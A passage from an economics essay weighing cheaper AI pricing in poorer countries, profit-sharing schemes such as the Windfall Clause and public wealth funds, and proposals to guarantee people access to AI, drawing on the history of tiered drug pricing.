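where μ is the amount of profit the developer would give up to provide one dollar to the average household, and w is the welfare weight of the buyers in a particular market. Take a developer with μ = 0.5 that gives buyers in the rich country a weight of 1. It charges them about 46.70 dollars. In the poor country, where demand follows P = 30 − Q, its price depends on the weight:

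| Welfare weight of poor buyers | Price | Units sold | Developer's earnings there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (profit only) | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 23.33 | 6.7 | 22 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | −200 |

At a weight of 3, the developer sells below cost and covers the loss from its earnings in the rich country. This is a wasteful way to help, because the last buyer values the service at 10 dollars and would rather have the 20 dollars it costs to supply.

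The developer must also decide who counts as poor. Varian's survey includes a result he calls the Happy Hours Theorem: a seller seeking profit always makes the low-price group too small. When the seller has chosen the group's size to maximise profit, adding a few more buyers would cost it almost nothing, while those buyers would gain the whole discount. So a developer that wants to help at little cost to itself could start by offering its lower prices in more countries.

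Separating richer from poorer buyers need not reduce the seller's profit. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) studies how to divide a market to benefit buyers with a low willingness to pay. The best division puts richer and poorer buyers in different groups, and the seller sometimes earns more than it would with one price. A regulator could pursue the same aim by specifying options the firm must offer everyone. *Inequality-Aware Regulation* (2026) models such a regulator, which gives separate weights to each type of buyer and to profit.

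### What happened with medicines

Drug companies have long charged poorer countries less, which is called tiered pricing. Their position resembles an AI developer's, because research costs a lot, each extra dose costs little and patents keep rivals out. *A win-win solution?* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011) reviewed a decade of these prices. The team came from Harvard and Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that campaigns for cheaper medicines. *Profits First, Health Second* covers the later case of Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug.

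| Product | Discounted price | Higher price elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovaldi, per course | $900 (Egypt, India, Pakistan) | $84,000 (US) | 93 |
| Pneumococcal vaccine, per dose | $3.50 to $7 (poorest countries) | $71 (US) | 10 to 20 |
| Lopinavir/ritonavir for HIV, per year | $500 (Africa and least developed countries) | $7,775 (Honduras) | 16 |
| Capreomycin for tuberculosis, per vial | $4 (World Health Organization programmes) | $40.95 (rich countries) | 10 |
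| Liposomal amphotericin B, per vial | $18 (for a parasitic disease in poor countries) | $153 (UK private market) | 8.5 |

Discounts this large must have let some buyers afford medicines they otherwise could not. There is much weaker evidence on how many more patients were treated. *Profits First, Health Second* cites a review of 53 company schemes to cut prices in poorer countries, which found that 94 percent of the evaluations were of low or very low quality. Moon and colleagues think the discounts on tuberculosis drugs probably improved access. But patients also need clinics and diagnoses, and in 2009 only about 30,000 of an estimated 440,000 new patients with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis began treatment.

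Middle-income countries often fared badly. Honduras paid about six times as much as Brazil for the HIV drug lopinavir/ritonavir in 2006, although its income per person was a quarter of Brazil's. Brazil was a larger customer and could credibly threaten to override the patent. Bristol-Myers Squibb charged a third more for another HIV drug in southern Africa, which has the world's highest rates of HIV, than in other poor countries. Average income is also a poor guide to what people can pay where inequality is high. A company selling in South Africa or Brazil may set a price that is affordable for the middle class but too high for the poor.

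The discounted prices did not keep falling, either. Abbott held its lowest price for lopinavir/ritonavir at 500 dollars for seven years and cut it to 440 only after a generic version appeared at 470. Novartis offered a malaria treatment "at cost" for 2.40 dollars for five years, then cut the price to 1.50 as competitors arrived. For 15 of 18 HIV drugs in one large set of purchases, the tiered price was 23 to 498 percent higher than the generic price. Moon and colleagues conclude that competition should be the default wherever a market is large enough to support several producers, but they make an exception for small markets. Eli Lilly's tiered prices for two tuberculosis drugs stayed below those of generic producers because few patients were buying.

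Companies also had to protect their high prices. *Innovative Approaches to Increase Access to Medicines in Developing Countries* describes contracts with confidential rebates, which help prevent traders from exporting cheap drugs to rich countries. Pfizer avoided the problem by launching one HIV drug at a single world price. *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices* notes that a single price also spares a company complaints from countries that would otherwise pay more.

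Some buyers have contracts that entitle them to the lowest price a supplier charges anyone. These clauses discourage discounts for the poorest buyers, because the supplier must then offer richer buyers the same price. The Pan American Health Organization, which buys vaccines for Latin America, has such a clause in its contracts. GSK had agreed to supply a pneumococcal vaccine to the poorest countries for 7 dollars a dose, falling to 3.50, but would not extend that price to Latin America. The organization at first declined to buy the vaccine, then accepted a price of 14.85 dollars after Brazil had agreed to pay 16.

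### What carries over to AI

Resale could be a greater problem for AI than for medicine, because sharing a password takes seconds while pills must be shipped across a border. Developers can limit sharing by capping usage and checking where payment cards were issued. Access through an API, the connection that lets software send requests to a model, is harder to protect. A firm in a low-price country could buy API access and sell an application to customers anywhere, and the developer might struggle to tell that firm from a local business with foreign clients. Tariffs and transport costs offer no protection for AI, but of the safeguards in Varian's survey, weaker versions of the product and contract terms that forbid resale seem the most practical.

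Buyers of AI can also compare prices. A multinational company that pays full price in New York may ask to buy for all its staff through its Mumbai office, where the price is lower. A developer that expects such requests will hesitate to publish a low price.

Freezing a discounted price would matter even more for AI. If costs fell as fast as the OECD's price index for models did between January 2024 and April 2026, a price set at cost at the start of that period and never changed would have been almost five times cost by the end. A useful promise to poor countries would therefore tie the price to cost, or to the price in rich countries, and let outsiders check it.

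Cheap open-source models play a role similar to that of generic drugs. According to *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, they attract cost-sensitive users while expensive closed models keep high-value work. But unlike a generic pill, which contains the same drug as the original, an open model may be less capable than the best closed one. Differential pricing matters most when this quality gap is large.

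### What AI companies charge in India

India is the clearest current example. From 4 November 2025, OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go, a low-cost subscription. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) reports that the subscription then renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels. Google and Perplexity also offered their own paid plans free, Google with the phone company Jio and Perplexity with Jio's rival Airtel.

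Open Magazine's *Claude AI Gets India Pricing In Rupees* (July 2026) lists the rupee prices Anthropic introduced for its Claude subscriptions. Claude Pro costs ₹2,033 a month before sales tax, or about ₹2,399 after tax. Claude Max, which allows much heavier use, starts at ₹11,999, and the Team plan for businesses starts at ₹2,399 a seat. The magazine says the main benefit is that customers avoid a currency conversion. The Pro price is more than $20 before tax at any exchange rate below 100 rupees to the dollar, so it does little for people who could not afford a US subscription.

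Income per person in India is roughly ₹20,000 a month. ChatGPT Go, at ₹399 a month, costs 2 percent of that, and Claude Pro costs 12 percent. In the United States, where income per person is roughly $7,000 a month, a $20 subscription costs about 0.3 percent. At the same share of income, a plan in India would cost about ₹57. Many Indians earn well below the average, and for them even ChatGPT Go is a serious expense.

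OpenAI has also moved towards pricing by person. Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* reports that some subscribers who try to cancel are offered three months at ₹99 a month. The offer may appear after they give price as their reason and name Google's Gemini as the alternative. The discount goes to people who try to cancel, who are not necessarily the poorest.

These offers look like ordinary market entry. A company that cared only about profit would also charge less in India, just as the monopolist in the example charges the poor country 25 dollars. It might well give away a year's service to win customers who will later pay, particularly while rivals are doing the same. It can also earn money from advertising. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would show ads to those users to earn more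 from the product ahead of a planned stock market listing. Subscribers to its more expensive plans would not see ads.

Low prices benefit users whatever the company's motive, as when someone in India uses a better model free for a year, and national free-access deals can go further. But a company entering a market has no reason to cut its price to cost, or to serve people who will never become paying customers. Its low prices may also keep rivals out. Abbott held at least 80 percent of the developing-country market for lopinavir/ritonavir between 2006 and 2008, and Moon and colleagues warn that a price low enough to deter generic producers can leave buyers paying more in the long run. An Indian AI company selling subscriptions faces the same difficulty when it competes with a free year of ChatGPT.

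### Designing a menu of models and tokens

Within a country, developers mostly rely on menus. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) derives the menu that would earn a monopolist the most. Each buyer has many tasks and can improve the results by giving the model more text to work from, letting it write more, or fine-tuning it (training it further on relevant data). Each of these brings diminishing returns. The seller knows how these inputs affect quality but not how much any particular buyer values quality.

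With a standard formula for quality, a single number, θ, captures everything about a buyer that matters to the seller. It rises with the value of each task and with the number of tasks. The seller bases each plan on an adjusted value,

φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ),

where F(θ) is the share of buyers with a lower θ and f(θ) is the density of buyers at θ. The deduction reflects the airline's problem. Improving a cheap plan tempts buyers of more expensive plans to switch down, so the seller must leave them a better deal too. It raises the quality of each plan until a further improvement would cost more than φ(θ), and it offers nothing to buyers whose φ(θ) is negative.

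The seller can offer this menu as plans that combine an upfront fee with a price per token equal to marginal cost multiplied by θ/φ(θ). In one example, in which the value and number of tasks vary evenly across buyers, φ(θ) = (3θ − 1)/2. A buyer in the middle of the range, with θ = 0.5, pays twice marginal cost per token. The buyer with the highest possible value, θ = 1, pays marginal cost per token but an upfront fee more than eight times the middle buyer's. Buyers with θ below one third get no plan. They make up 56 percent of potential customers, and all of them would gain more from a small amount of use than it costs to supply.

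Real price lists share some of these features. Bergemann and colleagues note that OpenAI's higher subscription tiers offer better models and more requests, and that OpenAI charges less for work that can wait. In Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), a later version of the theory, buyers commit to a budget and spend it on tokens priced at marginal cost. Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes a similar commitment in Anthropic's contracts with large companies and advises buyers to challenge the usage forecast behind it. IT Brief UK reports a wider move in 2026 from flat subscriptions towards charging by use. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) adds speed to the menu, so buyers can pay less for slower answers.

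A developer cannot tell from a buyer's choice of plan whether the buyer has little money or little interest. A rural clinic with urgent cases and little money may have the same θ as a wealthy hobbyist with an idle question, so both would choose the same plan or buy nothing. To favour the clinic, the developer needs other information, such as the buyer's location or proof that it is a clinic.

### Putting research and investment first

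Schnidman and Korinek's proposal to favour research and investment over consumption would sort buyers by what they do with AI. The argument for it is that some uses benefit people other than the buyer. Suppose a developer has enough chips to supply one more unit. A video editor would pay 60 dollars for it. A university laboratory can pay only 40, but its results would be worth another 100 to people who will never pay the laboratory. In a market, the editor gets the unit, although the laboratory would have created 80 dollars more in value.

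Research can also raise growth, because many people can use a discovery at once and later researchers can build on it. Investment has a lasting effect too, since a factory designed with AI keeps producing long after an evening's entertainment is over. The gains from giving research priority access would be largest if AI were its main constraint, and smaller if laboratories were waiting for equipment or for patients to complete a trial.

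A discount for researchers need not delay anyone else if the developer has enough computing capacity to supply everyone. When capacity is scarce, consumers must pay more or wait longer, and those with the least to spend are likely to wait longest. Researchers with priority and users with discounts in poor countries would then compete for the same chips. Many of the laboratories at the front of the queue would be in rich countries, and their discoveries might reach the poor late and at a high price. The drug Sovaldi, for example, was a breakthrough, but India was paying 900 dollars for it when generic companies could have sold it at a profit for 150 to 300 dollars.

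The developer would also have to decide what counts as investment. Companies would have an incentive to label ordinary work as research, and a discount for laboratories would encourage resale, just as a discount for India does. A student learning mathematics from a chatbot is investing in her future earnings, and a farmer asking how to treat a diseased crop is protecting next season's income, but both may look to the developer like consumers on a cheap plan.

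## The case for charging market prices and sharing the profits

A farmer who never uses AI gains little from even a large discount on it, and lower prices don't replace the wages of a copywriter who has lost her job to AI. Payments can help both of them, and a developer that charges market prices has more money to give.

### Giving compared with cutting the price

If the monopolist in the one-market example gives away the 1,600 dollars it earns at a price of 60, users keep 800 in consumer surplus. If it sells at its cost of 20 instead, users get 3,200 and nobody else gets anything. Let w be the value of a recipient's dollar compared with a user's. Giving is better if

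1,600 × w + 800 > 3,200,

so w must be above 1.5. Users lose 2,400 dollars for recipients to gain 1,600. Each donated dollar costs users the dollar they pay and another 50 cents in deadweight loss.

Whether recipients clear that bar depends on who they are and how much weight the donor gives to poverty. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, anyone with less than two thirds of a typical user's income clears it. That is most of the world if the users are mainly in rich countries. Under Lehr and Restrepo's US welfare weights, which barely favour the poor, giving falls far short of the bar.

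Training costs make it harder to justify charging the monopoly price and donating the profits. In the example, training costs 1,000 dollars, which leaves the monopolist only 600 to donate, while the break-even price would give users 1,280 more than the monopoly price does. Donating is therefore better only if a dollar to a recipient counts more than 2.1 times as much as a dollar to a user.

A developer can also choose a price between these extremes. Raising the price from 20 to 21 dollars brings in 79 dollars for recipients and costs users 79.50, so almost nothing is wasted. Raising it from 59 to 60 brings in one more dollar and costs users 40.50. Leaving fixed costs aside again, the price that does the most good is 20 + 80 × (w − 1)/(2w − 1):

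| Value of a recipient's dollar (w) | Best price | Consumer surplus | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 46.67 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| 5 | 55.56 | 988 | 1,580 |

At a weight of 1.5, selling at cost and donating the full monopoly profit are equally good, and a price of 40 is better than either. The case for charging close to the monopoly price therefore depends on giving the profits to people much poorer than the users.

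### How the Windfall Clause would work

All of this supposes that the developer really does give its profit away. To hold developers to it, O’Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies sign the Windfall Clause while enormous profits are still a remote prospect. What a company owes depends on its annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output, because a profit that looks like a windfall today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. They sketch a schedule that works like income tax brackets:

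| Annual profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket, as a share of all profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 47% |

World output is now well over 100 trillion dollars a year, so the 1 percent rate would start at more than 100 billion dollars of profit and the 20 percent rate at more than 1 trillion. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the only company they knew of that earned enough to owe anything was the oil producer Saudi Aramco. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 percent of world output.

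Their worked example is a company that makes 5 trillion dollars in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be 268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first 268 billion dollars of profit. It owes 1 percent of the next 2.412 trillion, or 24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining 2.32 trillion, or 464 billion. The total is 488.12 billion dollars, just under 10 percent of its profit.

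The small payments in the second bracket, about what a large American company already gives to charity, are meant to let the company and the recipients get used to the arrangement while little is at stake. A company that had been paying for years would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the company always keeps more when it earns more and has no reason to hold its profit down.

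The contract would need to cover attempts at evasion. A company might move profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole group. A company might also sell its AI to one that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit.

In the worked example, shareholders keep more than 90 percent of the profit before tax, so the clause is a poor justification for high prices. Suppose the monopolist in the one-market example donates a tenth of its profit. If a shareholder's dollar counts the same as a user's, a recipient's dollar would have to count more than six times as much for this to beat selling at cost. If shareholders' gains don't count at all, it would have to count more than fifteen times as much as a user's. The clause makes more sense for a company that would charge the market price anyway. Because the clause takes a share of profit, it doesn't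 change the most profitable price, so recipients gain without any further loss to users.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to win goodwill from customers and governments and to hire more easily. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one. Foreign governments may also be less likely to seize the assets of a company that has promised to share its profits worldwide. These benefits begin when the company signs, while the large payments come much later, if at all.

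O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost by supposing that a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of owing 488 billion dollars every year from 2060. They value that commitment at 649 million dollars, reducing each payment by 10 percent for every year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about 1.1 billion. Either sum is modest for a large technology company, especially since it covers the whole commitment. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about 414 million in cash in that year alone.

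The estimate is much more sensitive to how likely and how near the windfall is. For a company with a 10 percent chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the same method gives an expected cost of about 170 billion dollars. A company is therefore least willing to sign once the windfall looks likely and near. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this and called the project time-sensitive.

Investors may object earlier than that. If two developers have equal prospects and only one has pledged part of its profits, new capital will tend to go to the other. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying recipients in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on profits. They admit that this could require changing the company's charter, and that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably distorted investment.

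### Whether US courts would uphold it

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest. Courts there seldom second-guess business decisions, including gifts to charity, but they expect a gift to be reasonable. Their guide is the limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, which O'Keefe and colleagues give as 10 percent of taxable income. The payment in the worked example would be close to that limit, and a larger windfall would require payments well above it.

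O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signed. They compare the promise to share options. Early in 2005, investors valued Facebook at 100 million dollars. Later that year, the company granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually earned him more than 5.3 billion dollars before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for a company of that size to pay, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

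They also think a late challenge would fail. Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to sue, and a Delaware court would be reluctant to cancel a payment the company already owed to an innocent third party. In the modern cases they reviewed, no American court had struck down a corporate gift.

This is a good argument for a company that signs early, but a weaker one for a company whose directors already expect a windfall when it signs, because the expected cost is then large too. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that a contract this unusual could lead a court to depart from precedent.

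### When competitors would sign together

A developer might accept the clause more readily if its rivals were bound as well. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask when binding all of them would be in every company's interest. They start from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race, in which each company chooses how much care to take. Care slows a company down, the fastest company wins the whole prize, and the winner's level of care equals the probability of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

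How much care the winner takes depends on its lead and on what the model calls enmity, which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, losing to a rival is half as bad. When every company knows its rivals' abilities,

winner's safety = lead / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader would like to be more careful but would lose the race if it slowed down any further.

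A pledge to donate part of the prize makes losing less bad, because some of the money goes to the same causes whoever wins. Let τ be the share pledged, and let d measure how bad the companies consider a donation, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ × d). If both companies pledge 80 percent and d is 0.3, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.13. This is less than the leader's lead, so the leader can take full precautions and still win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 of the prize to 0.76, even though it gives most of the prize away.

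In the main case, two companies do not yet know who is ahead, and pledging everything leaves both better off as long as d is at most about 0.4. Bova and colleagues find that companies accept the clause more readily as the race becomes more dangerous, for example when there are more competitors or they are more evenly matched. Companies that signed early would usually still prefer the clause to having none after learning who was ahead, although the leader would want to weaken it.

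These results need much larger pledges than O'Keefe and colleagues propose. A pledge of 10 percent, about what their schedule requires of a company whose profits equal 2 percent of world output, raises safety in the example above only from 0.40 to 0.43. In Bova and colleagues' model, any competitor can also block the clause by refusing to sign. And the company most likely to earn a windfall is one so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway, so it would make the donation and gain nothing in return.

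### Who would spend the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients of the profits. The first is a fund whose managers, experts in fields such as public health and economics, would make grants wherever they expected the money to do the most good. To prevent corruption, managers could come from different countries and be barred from approving grants that mainly helped their own. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third is a program that would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, overseen by a board that might include governments, AI companies and elected representatives.

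An equal payment to everyone is the easiest to defend, but it would be small. The $488 billion in the worked example would give each of ten billion people about $49 a year. O'Keefe and colleagues would not spend everything this way. They cite a finding by the charity evaluator GiveWell that preventing malaria did more good per dollar than handing out cash.

Expert grants could do more with the same money but give a few people a great deal of power over it. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes philanthropy as an inconsistent way to redistribute wealth that can worsen inequality if donors manage it badly. It places the Windfall Clause between philanthropy and taxation. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxes are often more legitimate and may be harder to avoid. They prefer the Windfall Clause when governments would spend tax revenue almost entirely on their own citizens, which matters if most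 of the world's AI profits arise in one or two countries.

### Profits may arrive after the losses

One of O'Keefe and colleagues' main aims is to compensate people who lose work to AI. The profits must be large enough to do this when the losses occur, and Jackson and Kanik find that they may not be.

In their monopoly model, workers who compete with AI earn the same as the price of the AI. At first, a government could not keep these workers as well off as they were before AI by taxing only the monopolist's profit, even if it took all of it. When companies first find AI worth buying, it costs almost as much as the worker it replaces, and the developer earns a thin margin on a small quantity. But the lower price cuts the pay of every worker who competes with the AI, including those who keep their jobs.

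Jackson and Kanik illustrate this with an economy that has equal numbers of workers who compete with AI and workers who can build it. Profit covers the losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when companies first adopted it. By their equations, profit would cover only about 5 percent of the losses when AI is 10 percent more productive than at adoption, and about 37 percent when it is twice as productive. The exact figures depend on the settings they chose, but under other settings the losses would still come before enough profit to cover them, because both the margin and the quantity sold are small near the start.

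The money would have to come from other people who gain. In the model, the workers who build AI earn more, and taxing them raises enough money at every stage because total wages keep growing. Jackson and Kanik would apply the same reasoning to owners of other scarce inputs, such as computing infrastructure, energy and land. In practice, a tax on AI builders would raise less if it drove highly paid engineers abroad.

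Jackson and Kanik also consider taxing all of the monopolist's profit, which in the model has the same effect as capping the price at its competitive level. But a company that keeps none of its profit has no financial reason to prefer one level of output to another. They assume that it produces as much as a competitive industry would. At a lower tax rate, the monopolist restricts output as much as it would without the tax.

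The Windfall Clause would help these workers even later than a profit tax would. A developer's profits could be just large enough to compensate them but still far below 1 percent of world output, and the developer would then owe almost nothing under the clause.

### A public wealth fund

A government could instead take a share of AI companies and pay the returns to its citizens. OpenAI proposed a version of this in April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, giving every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's proposals as early and exploratory. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence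 Age is a Policymercial* criticises the fund's mechanisms as vague.

The size of the public's stake soon became a political question. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American public own half of the AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). President Trump had also shown interest in public stakes (PYMNTS, 2026, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*). In July, Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*) cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested 5 percent. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

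Owning shares has a clear advantage over the Windfall Clause because the owner benefits from ordinary profits and any rise in the share price, without waiting for a windfall. A fund that holds shares also doesn't rely on a company to keep making payments. But a national fund pays only that nation's citizens, so Kenyans would get nothing from an American fund, though they might lose work to the same AI.

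Public ownership also gives the government a financial interest in high prices. If it owned half of the monopolist in the one-market example, cutting the price from 60 dollars to 20 would cost the fund 800 dollars and benefit users by 2,400 dollars. The cut is still worth making if users and citizens are the same people, but a finance ministry that has already budgeted for the 800 dollars may oppose it.

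### Whether sharing comes too late

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that works on public participation in technology, objects that the Windfall Clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. Its essay, by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, compares a company whose profits equal 1 percent of world output with the Bell System, the former American telephone monopoly. The US government broke up Bell, even though its revenue, a much larger figure than its profit, peaked at about 0.4 percent of world output. Huang and Manning expect governments to split, regulate or nationalise an AI company long before it owes large payments. If governments did not, the company might be powerful enough to overturn or ignore the contract.

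Huang and Manning instead suggest early measures such as wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, support for open-source models, internet access in places that lack it, and applications that make workers more capable rather than replacing them. OpenAI's proposed "Right to AI" is a similar idea.

Huang and Manning understate how much a company would pay under the clause. They write that a company earning 10 percent of world output would donate about 1.81 percent of its profits, but under the proposed schedule it would donate 1.81 percent of world output, which is 18 percent of its profits. This error does not affect their point about timing, and Jackson and Kanik's result strengthens that point, because the workers who compete with AI lose pay well before the profits are large.

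The best reply is that the clause is insurance. If early measures succeed, or governments break up the company in time, there is no windfall and signing has cost almost nothing. If they fail, the contract is already in place. O'Keefe and colleagues present the clause as a complement to taxes and other policies, and Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may still be necessary. Sharing computing power now is compatible with a promise to share profits in 2060.

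But insurance is only useful if it pays out, and the objection about power is harder to answer here. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. They do not claim that these measures would be enough against one of the most powerful organisations in the world.

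Handing over shares at the start would be safer, because a company that wanted to keep the money would then have to take back property that others already owned, which is harder than failing to make a payment. But handing over shares would cost the company something from the first day, and the clause appeals to companies mainly because it will probably never cost them anything.

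## The case for guaranteed access

Donations, taxes and public funds all reach people as money. A developer or a government could instead give people the AI itself, as governments give children schooling whatever their parents earn. The aim is to give everyone a minimum level of access that does not depend on income, which no price above zero can do. Even if the developer in the one-market example sold at its cost of 20 dollars, someone with 5 dollars to spend could not afford it.

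Supporters usually compare AI with electricity. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) describe power lines reaching a rural American town in the 1920s and concede that many of the benefits arrived unevenly. Tech Policy Press' *To avoid a tokenocracy, ensure popular access to AI systems* uses the same history as a warning, noting that rural Americans waited decades for electricity and then fell behind again with the internet.

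Those who get access to AI late may fall further behind over time. Suppose a small accounting firm cannot afford the agents (AI systems that carry out whole tasks) that its larger rival uses. It loses clients and then has even less to spend on catching up. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, a paper for G20 ministers, warns that AI could deepen incumbents' advantages if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents.

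The telephone is a poorer comparison for AI because each new subscriber made everyone else's telephone more useful, which gave existing customers a reason to help pay for new ones. A household gains little when another household gets a chatbot. The case for guaranteed AI access therefore rests mainly on what people lose without it. That loss would grow if employers and public offices came to assume that everyone had an AI assistant to fill in forms.

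### What a guarantee has to settle

"AI for everyone" could mean one question a week to an old model, or an expert agent working all day. Anyone making an access commitment has to answer six questions.

- Who qualifies? A guarantee can cover all residents or one group, such as teachers. Limiting it to people on low incomes saves money, but some of them will never apply if they must first prove that they are poor.
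- Which model do they get? A promise of one named model loses value with each new release. A promise of the developer's best model may be unsafe to keep, and developers already withhold some models for that reason.
- How much can they use it? A few questions a day cost far less to supply than an agent that works for hours.
- How long does it last? A year is long enough to learn what AI can do, but too short to plan a business around.
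- What must they do or accept in return? Possible conditions include a course, an identity check, advertising, or letting the developer train on their conversations.
- Who pays? It could be the developer, taxpayers, advertisers or other customers. Aspen Digital's *Expanding Access to Public AI Models Slides* (2025) notes that almost every American utility has paid for rural connections out of revenue from usage, so customers who are cheap to reach help pay for those who are not.

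Guarantees of access can differ in the quality of the model and in how much people can use it, and generous terms on one can obscure poor terms on the other. An engineer would get little value from unlimited use of a weak model, or from the best model at three messages a day.

### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of policy, compares AI with clean water and argues that nobody should be excluded from modern life because they cannot pay. The right he proposes covers useful free tools but not unmediated access to the most advanced systems. He notes that most of OpenAI's users are already on its free plans. By that standard, OpenAI already supplies much of what he proposes to anyone with a device and a connection. His more demanding idea is that people should be able to switch providers and take their data with them, which would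 stop a free service from locking them in.

The right reappeared in April 2026 in OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The newsletter Rift Dispatch quotes the central passage, in which OpenAI compares access to AI with mass literacy efforts. OpenAI wants support for education, infrastructure, connections and training so that workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and underserved communities can use AI. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes this as treating AI as essential infrastructure and "ensuring affordable, widespread availability and training".

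Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes OpenAI's principle that some systems may need safety controls, and that taking part in the economy should depend on useful and affordable AI, not on the most powerful models. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warning to the G20. If large companies pull ahead because they have the most capable agents, a guaranteed basic model will not help a small accounting firm catch up.

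The main weakness of the proposal is that it obliges no one to provide the AI. A child's right to schooling means something because a government has to provide the school. OpenAI's summary names no such provider and doesn't specify how much use people would get or for how long. People could also still have to pay a significant amount for "affordable" access.

OpenAI is now paying others to work out some of the details. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces 14 grants totaling $1 million, plus up to $1 million in API credits. One recipient, the European Centre for International Political Economy, will write a practical framework for a "Right to AI". Another, the Brazilian mathematics institute IMPA, will study what research institutions need before access to AI leads to scientific progress. Results are due in 2027.

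### Whose interests the proposal serves

Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported mixed reactions to OpenAI's paper. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser on AI policy in the US Senate, gave OpenAI credit for writing the ideas down but found most of them familiar. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate's outcome.

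In Tech Policy Press, the researcher Eryk Salvaggio objects that OpenAI is asking governments to pay for the company's expansion. He notes that OpenAI's paper turns directly from underserved communities to building the energy infrastructure for AI faster, even though data centres harm these communities most directly.

The one-market example shows how much a developer could gain from a badly designed guarantee. As a monopolist, it sells 40 units at 60 dollars each, for a profit of 1,600 dollars. If a government bought the service for all 100 potential users at the same price, the profit would rise to 4,000 dollars. The developer would also have an incentive to raise the price, because users who pay nothing would not leave. A guarantee therefore needs to limit what the developer can charge the government, so that it does not become a subsidy to the developer.

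Salvaggio also cites OpenAI's opposition in 2024 to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. The legislature passed the bill, OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it, and he did. A public cluster would have been one way to provide a right to AI without letting a private developer set the terms. But the bill would also have required developers to undergo audits, report incidents and follow safety protocols, so OpenAI's opposition is weak evidence of its view of the cluster. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to a state regulating such matters at all.

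OpenAI's financial interest in guaranteed access is a reason to check who gets paid, but it isn't a good reason to reject the policy, because a government could accept the idea and buy the service from another provider. *Position* (Mushkani, 2025) uses the phrase "Right to AI" to mean a public right to help shape AI as well as use it. OpenAI's version mostly leaves out the right to help shape it.

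### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman suggested a more radical guarantee on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Instead of a universal basic income, everyone might receive a slice of the computing power behind a future model, which he called GPT-7. They could use it, sell it, or donate it to a cause such as cancer research. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* makes the milder claim that every individual, business and country needs a way to get "their own slice of compute".

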